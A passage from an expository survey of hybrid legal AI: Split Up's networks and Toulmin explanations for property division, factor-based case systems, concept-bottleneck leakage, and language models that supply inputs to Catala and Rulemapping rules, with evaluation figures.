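Judges had decided the training cases in 1993, mostly in Melbourne. People who tried the program noticed that it reflected Melbourne judges better than judges in what Zeleznikow and Stranieri call "the more conservative outlying states". Attitudes could also change. Politicians were already calling for a presumption that husbands and wives contribute equally, and such a presumption would have made the learned weights for contributions out of date.

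### Thirty-five linked arguments

There were far too few cases to train one network on all 94 variables. Stranieri and Zeleznikow cite rules of thumb that put the number of examples needed in the tens of thousands. The data would also have had many gaps, because a childless couple has no values for the variables about children.

The experts therefore arranged the variables in a hierarchy. At the top, the percentage depends only on the spouses' relative contributions, their relative future needs and the wealth of the marriage. Relative contributions depend in turn on direct contributions, indirect contributions, work in the home and the length of the marriage. The hierarchy continues down to facts that a user can enter, such as how many years the couple were married. It contains 35 small decisions, which the researchers called arguments, and the conclusion of one argument becomes an input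 to the next.

Each argument used either a network or a set of rules. Stranieri and Zeleznikow counted 20 networks and 15 rule sets in 2000, and Stranieri and colleagues give the same figures in an account that cites the main 1999 journal article. The 1997 paper has 21 networks and 14 rule sets, so one argument may have later changed from a network to rules. Some later summaries give 14 networks and 21 rule sets, which looks like the 1997 count with the labels swapped.

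The networks were tiny, with a single hidden layer each. The one for the percentage had 15 inputs, five for each of its three factors. For example, the contributions inputs stood for the husband having contributed much more than the wife, more, about the same, less or far less, and only one of the five was on at a time. The sizes of three networks show how much the hierarchy simplified the problem:

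| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Outputs | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage split | 15 | 12 | 13 | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 |
| Relative contributions | 20 | 8 | 5 | 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 |
| Relative needs | 8 | 3 | 5 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

The counts of combinations rest on the assumption that all factors in a network have the same number of values, which is consistent with the number of inputs. With 103 judgments, the developers could hope to see most of the 16 combinations of needs and a fair share of the 125 at the top level. One judgment could also serve as an example for many arguments. A childless couple's case was left out of the training files for arguments about children.

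The hierarchy only partly solved the shortage of data. The percentage network had 15 × 12 + 12 × 13 = 336 weights between its units, about three for every judgment. Real couples also cluster around a few common combinations, so many of the 125 possible combinations probably never appeared in the training data. For those, the network's output depended on how it generalised from the combinations that did appear.

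Splitting the task also discards information. A wife who can't work because she is ill and one who is caring for a disabled child might both be rated as having "much greater needs". From then on, the program treats them alike, though a judge might also see the second wife's care as a contribution. The method assumes that the five values contain everything about needs that matters to the percentage.

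The hierarchy keeps out irrelevant facts. Stranieri and colleagues require a reason, usually a statute or a precedent, for treating each input as relevant, and they give the wife's hair colour as an example of a fact that fails this test. A network inside one of these arguments can't learn from hair colour or from a square bracket in the judgment, because it never receives them. It can still give too much or too little weight to the facts it does receive.

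### One couple's path to 65%

Zeleznikow and Stranieri give part of an example in which a husband is likely to receive 65% of the property. In the version below, the upper-level values are theirs, but the names and the lowest-level facts are invented.

Mark and Helen are divorcing. Split Up goes through four stages:

1. **Wealth.** The program asks about the house, savings and other assets, and the rules decide which of them belong to the common pool. From the value of the pool, another rule classes the marriage as one of average wealth.
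2. **Contributions.** Mark brought far more money into the marriage, so his direct contribution is "much more" than Helen's. His indirect contribution is also "much more", and they did about the same amount of work in the home. The contributions network concludes that Mark has contributed much more than Helen. (This network also considers the length of the marriage, which the published example leaves out.)
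3. **Needs.** Both are healthy and have steady jobs. Small networks assess each spouse's capacity to work, employment prospects and overall needs, and another network compares the two. It concludes that their future needs are similar.
4. **Percentage.** The final network receives "much more", "similar" and "average". Three of its 15 inputs are on, and the strongest of its 13 outputs is the one for 65%.

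The rules in the first stage could produce an ordinary trace. In the other stages, the program has a record of each network's inputs and conclusion, but no reason why those inputs led to that conclusion.

### The explanation the user sees

To supply the missing reasons, the researchers turned to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who proposed in 1958 that arguments in every field have the same basic parts. The claim is what someone asserts, and the data are the facts offered in support. The warrant justifies the step from the data to the claim, and the backing gives the authority for the warrant. In an example from Stranieri and colleagues, the claim is that Mario is probably a Catholic, the data are that he is Italian, and the warrant is that most Italians are Catholic. A census could serve as the backing.

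Toulmin also included a modality, such as "probably", and a rebuttal, which states when the claim would not hold. Split Up's explanations used only the claim, data, warrant and backing. The experts worked out these parts for each of the 35 arguments, and the program filled in the values for the couple. If Helen's lawyer keeps questioning the prediction that Mark will receive 65%, Split Up displays the argument in stages:

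| The lawyer's question | What Split Up displays | Part of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Why 65%? | Mark contributed much more; the couple's future needs are similar; the marriage is of average wealth | Data |
| Why do these facts lead to that result? | Past contributions are rewarded; future needs are taken into account if significant | Warrant |
| What is the authority for that? | Section 79(4) of the Family Law Act; the case of *Noel v Noel* | Backing |

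The lawyer may instead dispute one of the facts, such as that Mark contributed much more. Split Up then opens the argument one level down, which has this fact as its claim. The argument's data are that Mark's direct and indirect contributions were much greater than Helen's and that they did about the same in the home. The warrant is that direct, indirect and homemaking contributions have equal weight. The lawyer can continue in this way down to the facts the user entered, much as a physician could type HOW in MYCIN.

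This is far more useful to a lawyer than a list of SHAP scores, because it cites a statute and a precedent and breaks the decision into claims that the other side can dispute separately. Stranieri and Zeleznikow wrote in *Split up* (1998) that judges, registrars, mediators and lawyers would use the program differently but would all rely on its explanations.

### How well it predicted

Zeleznikow and Stranieri measured error by counting positions on the scale of possible answers. If the judge's award was in position 3 and the network chose position 5, the error was 2. When a network turned on two outputs, they used the average of the two positions. The steps between positions appear to be 5 percentage points near the middle of the scale and 10 towards the ends, so an error of three positions would be at least 15 percentage points. They considered an error of 5 percentage points minor, but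 an error of 20 a real mistake.

Split Up's developers divided the cases into five groups and used each in turn to test a network trained on the other four. They stopped training once errors of three or more positions occurred in at most 3% of cases, because further training might have fitted the network too closely to the old cases. The percentage network made such errors in exactly 3% of cases, a figure that is partly a result of the stopping rule.

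Their results for smaller errors are ambiguous. The percentage network's figures are 12% for errors of two positions, 16% for one and 31% for half a position. If each figure includes all larger errors, the network missed the judge's exact percentage in 31% of cases. But that reading is impossible for two of the other networks, which have more errors listed at three positions than at two. If each figure covers a separate range, the percentage network's errors add up to 62%. Either way, at most 15% of its answers were two or more positions away from the judge's.

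That is a respectable result for such a small file, but it needs a baseline for comparison. If most husbands received between 50% and 60%, a program that always answered 55% would also make few large errors. The figures also describe each network separately. In use, the needs network passes its mistakes to the percentage network, which cannot detect them.

The researchers also gave the facts of three cases to eight lawyers and compared the lawyers' predictions with Split Up's. Stranieri and Zeleznikow concluded from their evaluations that the system performed well and that users accepted it. But they admitted that its predictions were sometimes "quite at odds" with the lawyers', and thought the small training set was usually the most likely cause. By 2000 they were trying to make the training set ten times larger.

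Three cases are too few to show how often the program went badly wrong. If it made a serious mistake in one case out of five, it would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of making none in three cases. Asking more lawyers helps show how much lawyers differ, but it doesn't add cases. In *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, Governatori, Bench-Capon and colleagues call the comparison a "small evaluation experiment", which seems fair.

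Judges, registrars, mediators and lawyers also tried the program. Zeleznikow and Stranieri report that these users were impressed, and that most praised the hierarchy of factors as a guide to making the decision systematically. People had written the hierarchy by hand, and it would have been just as useful on paper.

### The same warrant for every percentage

The warrant in Mark and Helen's case doesn't explain why Mark should receive 65% rather than 60% or 80%, since past contributions would be "rewarded" at any of these figures. Split Up displays the same warrant and backing whatever percentage the network produces, because they are attached to the argument rather than to the network's answer. If the network mistakenly gave Mark 35%, the program would still show the lawyer that past contributions are rewarded. A careful reader might notice that mistake, but if the network gave 80%, nothing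 in the explanation would show that the figure was too high.

In later versions of the template, the researchers split Toulmin's warrant into two parts. One gave the reason each fact was relevant, citing section 79(4) for contributions, section 75(2) for needs and precedents for wealth. The other gave the reason the method of reaching the claim was appropriate. For the percentage, this reason was that the network had learned from 103 unreported cases by an established training method. That accurately describes where the figure came from, but it too is identical for every couple.

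Stranieri and colleagues then added a place for a "claim value reason", explaining why the answer was one value and not another. A judge who fills in the template can write this reason, but nobody has one to enter when a network produces the value. An expert could write a reason for each of the 125 combinations in advance, but an expert who could explain all 125 percentages would have little need for the network.

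The other weakness is that the explanation doesn't depend on how the program reached its conclusion. Zeleznikow and Stranieri considered this an advantage, because a developer could replace a network with rules and keep the same explanation. Like Hunter, they appealed to legal realism, in their case to the idea that judges decide first and justify afterwards. Family Court judges did not have to give reasons until 1990. On this view, Split Up imitated the judges in both its predictions and its explanations. Yet in the same paper they call the inability to explain the major drawback of combining rules with networks.

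The warrant about equal weights shows how the explanation can differ from the calculation. If each comparison is scored from −2 for "far less" to +2 for "much more", Mark's three contributions score 2, 2 and 0. With equal weights they average 1.33, which is closer to "more" than to "much more". The steps on the scale may not be equally large, but if they are, a network that answers "much more" has given less weight to work in the home than to the other contributions. Helen would then have a good ground for objecting, but she would not learn of it from the explanation, which states that all contributions count equally.

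Bench-Capon's experiments suggest that this is a practical risk. Two of his networks were about 99% accurate while ignoring the claimant's age. A template for that benefit would have listed age among the data for every decision and cited the statute to show that age was relevant.

The explanation does describe part of the process accurately, however. It lists the values that the network received and the claims that the program passed up from the lower arguments. It omits only the step inside each network, which leaves much less unexplained than in a single network with 94 inputs. There is also a dispute over whether the templates explain the prediction or only justify it.

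The networks were also small enough for a more direct remedy. A developer could have run all 125 combinations through the percentage network and printed the answers as a table. The table would have a fidelity of 100%, which extracted rules seldom reach. It would show Helen's lawyer what Mark would receive if his contribution were only "more" than hers, but it wouldn't give a legal reason for the difference.

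### Trials and successors

Split Up seems to have remained a research system that professionals tried out. Nettle's *Technology and the law* reports that Family Court judges, registrars and family lawyers had been trialling it. IRCAI, an AI research centre linked to UNESCO, still lists it in a directory of tools for courts. The entry, *Split-Up*, describes it as helping judges to divide property and is based on a 2023 UNESCO toolkit. Neither account is good evidence that a court uses the program today.

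The researchers also thought Split Up could help in negotiation. A wife who knows what a court would probably award can judge whether her husband's offer is worth taking. She needs only a good forecast for this, so the weaknesses of the explanations matter less. Zeleznikow later stressed the system's value for people without a lawyer. They would benefit most from a forecast but would also find it hardest to tell when one was badly wrong.

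The argument templates outlasted the divorce networks. Stranieri and colleagues describe GetAid, a program for Victoria Legal Aid that assessed whether applicants deserved public funding for their cases. Its experts also struggled to explain how they combined the factors. The developers showed them every combination of factors in an argument as a hypothetical case, asked what they would decide, and trained a network on the answers. This is possible only when an argument has few inputs, but it avoids gaps in the training data and requires no past judgments.

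The same group built Embrace for refugee claims, with more than 200 arguments and no automatic conclusions. Tribunal members decided each point themselves, and the program turned their answers into a first draft of the written decision. This avoided Split Up's second weakness, because the person who reached each conclusion could also give the reason for it.

Few researchers in AI and law continued with neural networks after Split Up. Governatori and colleagues describe a sharp decline in published work between 1999 and 2017, and suggest that the lack of large datasets and the difficulty of justifying predictions may have contributed. When neural networks became popular again, researchers mostly trained them on the text of legal documents, without asking experts to choose the factors.

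## Learned factors with a symbolic decision step

Some researchers who returned to neural networks kept the experts' factors. They trained networks to find the factors in the text of a case and left the decision to written rules. This reverses the arrangement in Split Up, where the user entered the facts and networks weighed them.

Suppose the pension office writes down two grounds for excusing a late claim. Either the claimant was too ill to fill in forms, or the office knew about the hospital admission and did not extend the deadline. A claim then goes through four stages:

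1. **Input.** A claimant writes that he was in hospital with a broken leg until after the deadline, and that his sister rang the office to tell them.
2. **Factor finding.** A network trained on labelled letters scores each factor from 0 to 1. It gives "too ill to fill in forms" 0.2, "office knew about the admission" 0.9 and "office extended the deadline" 0.1. The program treats any score above 0.5 as a yes.
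3. **Decision.** The rules reject the ground of illness but accept the ground that the office knew, so the program excuses the late claim.
4. **Trace.** The program prints the three findings and the rule that fired.

If the office's phone log shows no such call, an official can change "office knew" to no and rerun the rules, and the program will refuse the claim. An official could not do this with a network trained only on outcomes, because the network has no separate entry for whether the office knew.

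### Factors in trade secrets law

The idea of a factor comes from a series of programs about American trade secrets law. HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s, compared a new dispute with precedents along "dimensions". One dimension was the number of times the plaintiff had disclosed the secret, with each further disclosure weakening the plaintiff's case (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2005, *Case-based reasoning and law*). HYPO cited a precedent for one side, answered it for the other by pointing out differences or citing another case, and drafted a rebuttal.

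Vincent Aleven and Ashley simplified dimensions into factors for CATO, a program that taught law students to argue with cases. A factor is either present or absent and favours one side. For example, "security measures" favours the plaintiff, and "disclosure in a public forum" favours the defendant. CATO also linked factors to broader legal reasons so it could argue about whether a difference between two cases mattered. In a controlled experiment, CATO taught the basic skills as effectively as an accomplished human instructor.

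Somebody still had to read every case and enter its factors. Brüninghaus and Ashley, in *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, blamed the cost of this work for the slow spread of such programs. They built SMILE to find the factors automatically. A companion program, IBP, then predicted the winner. It split the dispute into issues, such as whether the information was a secret, and formed a hypothesis about who should win each one. If past cases with the same factors had gone the other way, IBP tried to explain them away. It then combined its conclusions on the issues into a prediction.

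Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009), in *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, describe SMILE and IBP working together. SMILE labelled a new text by finding the most similar labelled examples and copying their factors. Labelling was difficult partly because factors are not plain facts. For a 1966 dispute about coin-handling equipment, the researchers' labels for SMILE included both "security measures" and "no security measures". Both can fit the same judgment because courts sometimes discuss the precautions a company took and the many it could have taken. For IBP, the researchers kept only the label the court seemed to emphasise.

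They report that IBP's results were "quite strong" and SMILE's "much weaker". In *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give figures for the first hybrid of this kind, almost certainly SMILE with IBP. Its logical model was over 90% accurate when people supplied the factors, but under 70% when a program did.

### Domain names and two-stage prediction

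*Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* (Branting, 2020) applies the design to disputes over domain names. A trademark owner can ask the World Intellectual Property Organization to transfer a domain name registered by someone else. The owner must show that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the domain name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.

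A rule can combine these three elements, but it can't recognise "confusingly similar" in a written complaint. Branting's team therefore trained a separate model for each of 46 factual features, such as "The domain name contains Complainant's trademark entirely". The features support or undermine the legal elements, which decide the case.

Branting argues that a symbolic decision step suits people without a lawyer, who mostly want to know what is missing from their case. If a complaint fails because it doesn't establish that the domain name is similar to the trademark, the program can list the facts that would have established it, such as the domain name consisting of the trademark plus an insulting word. A list of influential word patterns would not show the complainant which facts were missing.

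To reduce labelling work, the team annotated only 25 decisions and copied the labels to similar sentences in about 16,000 others. Copying introduces errors because the software can treat two sentences as almost identical when they differ only by the word "not". In a preliminary test on the panels' written decisions, a model using the copied labels identified 73% of the complaints that had failed, but only 30% of its predicted failures were correct. Its overall accuracy works out at about 83%, while always predicting that the complainant wins would have been right 91% of the time.

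### A model of the right to a fair trial

*Reasoning with Legal Cases* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2022) sets out a hybrid system for human rights law in which neural networks find the factors in a case and logic then determines the outcome. The researchers then built a model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial. The model finds no violation if the state satisfied all five main issues: general fairness, a public hearing, a reasonable time, the presumption of innocence and the minimum rights of the defence. It has 18 intermediate factors and 34 detailed ones below these issues. For example, the intermediate factor "access to court" is satisfied if the applicant could go before a tribunal or the state had legitimate reasons for limiting access.

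For *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023), 27 final-year law students labelled the judgments by reading the Court's legal reasoning and marking each point as satisfied, not satisfied or not relevant. If four out of five students thought a point was relevant, the case had an 80% chance of entering the training data as an example of that point, and a separate 20% chance of entering as an example without it.

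The networks received only the Court's statement of the facts, because a new case has no legal reasoning to read yet. Mumford and colleagues trained one network for each of the 57 points on 80% of the 673 cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. They compared the results with always giving the more common answer and with guessing at random:

| Level | Accuracy | Accuracy of the more common answer | F1 for relevant points | F1 of random guesses |
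|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 issues | 81.0% | 78.9% | 55.0 | 32.8 |
| 18 intermediate factors | 88.2% | 89.0% | 36.6 | 16.2 |
| 34 detailed factors | 88.2% | 90.0% | 38.2 | 14.8 |

Most factors are irrelevant in most cases, so a program that never found any intermediate or detailed factor would have been slightly more accurate than the networks. Such a program would be useless, however, and the F1 scores show that the networks were much better than chance at finding relevant factors. They were still far from reliable, since F1 for the detailed factors ranged from 0 to 75 and was lowest for those that few cases raised.

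The networks also learned only whether a point was relevant, because the researchers had merged "satisfied" and "not satisfied" into one label. A network might detect that a case was about delay without predicting whether the delay was unreasonable. The rules cannot determine an outcome without that prediction, so the experiment produced no outcome accuracy to compare with a direct predictor's.

Other figures for the same court give only a rough comparison. In their paper on annotation, Mumford and colleagues report that the symbolic model is over 90% accurate, while programs that learn outcomes directly rarely exceed 80%. But people had already identified the factors the symbolic model started from, which is most of the work. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) reports that a direct predictor, which gave no reasons for its predictions, scored 68.83% across all Articles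 on what the paper describes as the first realistic test set. Mumford and colleagues mention preliminary findings that the hybrid improves performance, especially where data are scarce, but give no figures.

The statement of facts may not contain enough information for either method. *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, also by Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, reports that when 41 students predicted outcomes from the facts alone, their predictions agreed with one another only about 70% of the time. It concludes that the facts are not enough for accurate classification, whatever the reader's legal background.

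### How errors add up

Small errors in finding factors can become large errors in decisions. Bench-Capon's hospital-visit benefit requires a claimant to meet six conditions. Suppose a network reads each condition correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. A valid claim succeeds only if the network reads all six correctly:

0.95⁶ = 0.735

A claim that fails on one condition gets through only if the network misreads that condition and reads the other five correctly:

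0.05 × 0.95⁵ = 0.039

The program would therefore refuse 26.5% of valid claims, but grant only 3.9% of claims that fail on a single condition. Bench-Capon's networks granted invalid claims instead, because they ignored some of the conditions. The written rules check all six conditions, so the program has six chances to refuse a valid claim by mistake. For 95% of valid claims to succeed, the network would have to be right about each condition 99.1% of the time.

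Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A confusing letter may lead the network to misread several conditions at once, but a valid claim fails whether the network misreads one condition or three. The share of valid claims that succeed would be 95% if all the errors fell on the same claims, and 70% if no two errors fell on the same claim.

The rule determines which side the errors harm. If any one of six conditions qualified a claimant, the program would wrongly grant 26.5% of claims that met none of them. In the Article 6 model, a state must satisfy all five issues, so factor errors would tend to produce false findings that a trial was unfair. The networks averaged 81% accuracy on the issues, so if their errors were independent, they would classify all five correctly in at most 35% of cases (0.81⁵). That figure covers only whether each issue was relevant.

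An office can shift errors between the two groups by changing the score at which it treats a condition as met. Suppose a lower threshold lets the network recognise 99% of conditions that are met, but also makes it accept 15% of those that are not. Then 94.1% of valid claims succeed, as do 14.3% of claims that fail exactly one condition. The office must also decide what to do when a letter doesn't mention a condition. Steging and colleagues suggest that looking for a reason to withhold the benefit may work better than checking that the claimant meets every condition.

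### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Outside law, researchers call the general form of this design a concept bottleneck model. One part, *g*, turns an input *x*, often an image, into scores for named concepts. Another part, *f*, predicts the answer from those scores, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). In the legal systems described above, people write *f* by hand, but most concept bottleneck models learn both parts from data.

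A learned *f* can use information in the concept scores that the concepts' names don't describe. If 100 late claimants were all in hospital and half of them won, knowing that a claimant was in hospital does not help predict who won. But the network might score "in hospital" at 0.97 for every winner and 0.91 for every loser, perhaps because the winners' letters came from solicitors. All 100 scores correctly mean "yes", yet *f* can predict every outcome by checking whether the score is above 0.94. The trace would still give the hospital stay as the basis for the decision.

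This is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind, task leakage, as

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

where *C* is the true concept, *Ĉ* is the network's score for it, *Y* is the outcome and *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the hospital example, the true concept carries 0 bits of information about the outcome and the score carries 1 bit, enough to settle every case. In another kind, inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept carries extra information about a different concept. The example also shows why accurate concept scores don't rule out leakage.

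With enough scores, *f* can separate the classes even if the scores' names are meaningless. Suppose a network summarises an image as two numbers, *u* and *v*, and a developer labels *u* + *v* "fur" and *u* − *v* "wings", though neither score measures fur or wings. Half the sum of the scores is *u* and half their difference is *v*, so *f* has all the information in the original summary. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) generalises this: if the classes can be separated using a summary of *d* numbers, a number of random concepts on the order of *d* will very probably still separate them. The paper proposes splitting the prediction into a tree of *m* smaller decisions with separate concepts, which would require about *m* times as many random concepts to separate the classes.

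*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two tests for leakage. In the first, the researchers retrain the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels reveal nothing about the image or the answer. If the model still predicts well, the information must be getting through some other way. In the second, they replace the model's concept scores with the true values. This should raise accuracy, so a fall suggests that *f* was relying on something else in the scores. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but an existing type called LF-CBM leaked strongly because its final step used information about the answer contained in the exact sizes of the scores.

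The second test resembles what an official does when correcting a factor. In a leaky system, replacing a wrong score with the right one may also remove the hidden signal that *f* was using, so an accurate correction can make the decision worse.

A low leakage score does not always mean that a model's concepts explain its answers, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, each trained once. The standard concept bottleneck had a task leakage of 0.052, and two more flexible designs had about twice as much. The fourth, ECBM, had only 0.002, but this was because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores cannot explain the answer.

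One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before it reaches *f*. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses models of this kind. In the hospital example, 0.97 and 0.91 both become "yes" and the signal disappears. Written rules that accept only yes or no provide the same protection. This strictness can reduce accuracy, however, because judges may respond to something missing from the list of factors that only a leaky model might pick up. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that restricting the final step to the concepts can substantially reduce performance.

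### Why the network found the factor

The trace faithfully shows how the program got from the factor findings to its decision, because it prints the rules that produced the decision. Where those rules state the law correctly, the trace also justifies the decision. But it ends at a network's score, whereas MYCIN's explanations ended at "You said so". The program can report that it gave "office knew about the admission" 0.9, but not which part of the letter led to that score or why it was enough.

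In *Argument Schemes for Factor Ascription*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson observe that researchers have studied how to weigh factors much more than how to decide whether a factor is present. They propose standard forms of argument for this second step. In *Explaining Factor Ascription*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that an explanation of the outcome must include this step too.

The omission matters most for factors that are themselves legal judgments. Whether a trial ended within a reasonable time is an open-textured question, and the students' labels recorded how the Court had answered it. A network that learned those answers would also be predicting past judgments, only on a smaller scale, and would have the same weaknesses. Mumford and colleagues acknowledge that their networks could score well without using the right rationale.

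They hoped to address this by highlighting the passages to which each network gave most weight. Branting reports an experiment on domain-name disputes in which this kind of highlighting did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of the 61 participants. Branting's alternative is to show the user training examples in which the feature was clearly present or absent. These examples clarify what the feature means, but they don't show why the network found it in this case.

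### Correcting a factor and paying for the labels

An unexplained finding can still be useful if someone can challenge it. In the six-condition example, about 88% of the wrongly refused claimants would be refused because of a single misread condition. The trace shows which condition failed, so the claimant can send in the missing proof and have the decision rerun. Few people would appeal against a wrongly granted claim, so the office would have to check a sample of granted claims itself.

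This works best when the factors are narrow. A claimant can dispute "the office did not know about your admission" with a phone bill, but "you did not have a good excuse" is hardly more informative than the refusal. But narrow factors take the most work to label. In a pilot for the Article 6 project, labelling the 34 detailed factors proved too demanding, so the students labelled the 18 intermediate ones. The researchers then calculated labels for the detailed factors with a formula that they admit may not be valid.

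After two hours of training, the 27 students worked for eight hours each, or 216 hours in total, to label 695 judgments about one Article of one convention. They gave the same label about 90% of the time, but much of this agreement was on points that plainly did not arise. They scored 0.57 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. No expert panel checked the labels. A change in the law could require new factors and another round of labelling.

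Language models can reduce some of this work. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024) describes using them to list factors from court opinions with little human help. Predictions based on these lists were moderately successful, but less so than those based on factors defined by experts. For an office that decides thousands of similar claims a year, even 216 hours of expert labelling would be a modest expense. A tribunal with a few dozen cases a year would probably do better to have a clerk enter the factors by hand, which would also avoid the network's errors.

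## Language models that supply inputs to written rules

A language model can look for factors without labelled training cases. The developer gives the model a description of the factor and the claimant's letter, and asks for a yes or no. For the late-claim rules, the prompt might be "Did the office know before the deadline that the claimant was in hospital?" The model can also write a sentence or two to support its answer. The system then applies the written rules to decide the claim, as before.

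In one version of this design, people write the rules and the language model supplies only the inputs. In the other, the model also turns the statute or contract into rules, which removes most of the remaining manual work. The model's mistakes can then affect everyone a rule applies to, whereas a wrong input affects only one claimant.

### Dutch insolvency law as a program

*Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) describes a system of the first kind for Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act. The article lets an insolvency practitioner, who manages a bankrupt's estate, undo earlier transactions that harmed the creditors. In one example, a director sells himself the company car months before the company goes bankrupt. He pays nothing because he sets the price against a loan he claims to have made to the company, so he recovers his claim in full at the expense of the other creditors.

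The practitioner can undo a transaction if it meets these conditions:

1. It is a legal act, such as a sale or a gift.
2. The debtor was under no legal obligation to carry it out.
3. It left the creditors worse off.
4. The debtor knew, or ought to have known, that it would do so.
5. If the other party gave something in return, that party also knew or ought to have known.

Knowledge is hard to prove, so two further articles help the practitioner by presuming that the parties to certain transactions in the year before the bankruptcy had it. The parties can rebut this presumption.

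The rules are written in Catala, a programming language for statutes that Denis Merigoux and colleagues published in 2021. Developers have used it mainly for tax law. A Catala program places each piece of code beside the passage of law it implements, and a lawyer and a programmer normally write it together. An insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar helped with this one. Writing the code raised questions that the Act leaves open, such as which day is one year before 29 February, for which the team chose 28 February.

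Boven and colleagues did not try to define "voluntary", "prejudice to creditors" or "knowledge" in Catala. The program treats them as yes-or-no inputs, much as the British Nationality Act program treated "good character", but here a language model supplies the answers. For the director's car, the main inputs might look like this (the dates are invented):

| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| Legal act by the debtor | Yes |
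| Nothing given in return | No |
| Dates of the sale and the bankruptcy | 1 March and 1 September 2025 |
| Voluntary | Yes |
| Creditors worse off | Yes |
| Buyer affiliated with the company | Yes |
| Presumption of knowledge rebutted by either side | No |

The program calculates that the sale took place within a year of the bankruptcy. Since the buyer was affiliated with the company, the program applies the presumption that both sides knew of the harm. Nobody has rebutted that presumption, so the practitioner can undo the sale.

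### Answering the open questions from earlier judgments

One prompt extracts the plain facts, including the dates. Three others deal with the open-textured terms, and each can draw on earlier judgments. To collect these judgments, Boven and colleagues searched more than 270,000 Dutch civil decisions for references to the relevant articles and kept 846. A language model then labelled each judgment by which of the three terms the court had ruled on.

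To decide whether the sale was voluntary, the system searches only judgments that ruled on that term. It picks those whose facts and reasoning most resemble the new case, and adds any decisions by higher or lower courts in the same disputes, since an appeal court may have overturned the first ruling. The language model receives these judgments with the facts of the new case and returns a yes or no with a written explanation.

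Boven and colleagues tested three language models on ten cases from outside the collection, giving them no retrieved earlier judgments, then five, then ten. GPT-5.5 reached the court's verdict in seven cases each time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in seven, seven and six cases, and Mistral Medium 3.5 in six each time. Retrieving judgments brought no clear gain in accuracy.

Most of the ten cases came from a journal that publishes legally interesting decisions, so they were harder than average. Practitioners settle routine cases with a letter that leaves no public record. With only ten cases, a system that got seven right could have a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The study reports no result for the language models without the rules, so it can't show whether the rules improved the verdicts.

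For the individual inputs, F1 was between 0.82 and 0.89 for voluntariness and between 0.75 and 0.86 for prejudice, but only between 0.10 and 0.25 for knowledge. The knowledge prompt returns eight answers per case, or 80 in all, and the published scores suggest that only five of these should have been "yes". If so, GPT-5.5 without earlier judgments found three of the five and wrongly answered "yes" to 16 others.

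Verdicts can be correct despite such poor inputs, because a mistake about one condition doesn't matter when another condition decides the case. For example, if the debtor had a legal obligation to make a payment, Article 42 doesn't apply, whatever the parties knew. Some of the correct verdicts may therefore have a faulty rationale, like the correct answers of Bench-Capon's networks.

### A misplaced date and a shared precedent

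In one of the ten cases, the transaction took place in 2005 and the court declared the bankruptcy in 2009. Mistral's explanation relied on the presumption of knowledge, as if the two events were less than a year apart. The Catala rules compared the dates and correctly rejected the presumption, but nothing corrected the explanation, which still cited a presumption that had played no part in the verdict.

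The verdict was still wrong, for another reason. All three models treated the debtor's knowledge as unproven, but the court took it as established because the other side had not disputed it sufficiently. The insufficient dispute was hard to infer from the facts the models received, and the rules could not supply it.

The other case concerned money that a debtor had passed on to a third party. GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited the same earlier judgment but reached opposite conclusions about whether this had harmed the creditors. Gemini accepted the practitioner's argument that the payment had removed funds the creditors could have claimed, and applied the judgment by analogy. GPT-5.5 distinguished the judgment on the ground that the payment only corrected a mistake by the bank. The court, like GPT-5.5, found no harm.

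Unlike SHAP scores or Split Up's fixed warrants, each explanation names a precedent that the other side can dispute. But the citation didn't determine the answer, because it could support either one. In a different case, GPT-5.5 cited a 2006 appeal ruling for its finding that a payment was voluntary, but it had reached the same finding without any earlier judgments. Separate tests are needed to find out whether such explanations describe what produced the answer.

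### Comparing the rules with the language model alone

Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested language models with and without written rules. The models had to decide whether German social media posts broke section 130(1) of the Criminal Code, which prohibits incitement to hatred. In Rulemapping, a lawyer draws the offence as a tree of yes-or-no questions joined by "and" and "or". The language model answers each question separately, using a short summary of the case law on that point, and ordinary software combines the answers.

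One post called for "German potatoes", an insult for ethnic Germans, to be wiped out. Under von Cossel's analysis, this is a call for violence against a protected group. But the post must also be likely to disturb the public peace, and it is not, because the majority population faces no realistic threat of exclusion. All three conditions are necessary, so the post is not punishable under this section, and a prosecutor who disagreed would know which answer to challenge.

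In the main comparison, the language model alone received the same legal material and an explanation of how the conditions combine, but nothing forced its verdict to follow from its answers. The table gives precision, the share of flagged posts that were punishable, and recall, the share of punishable posts that the system flagged:

| Language model | Precision with tree | Recall with tree | Precision alone | Recall alone |
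|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
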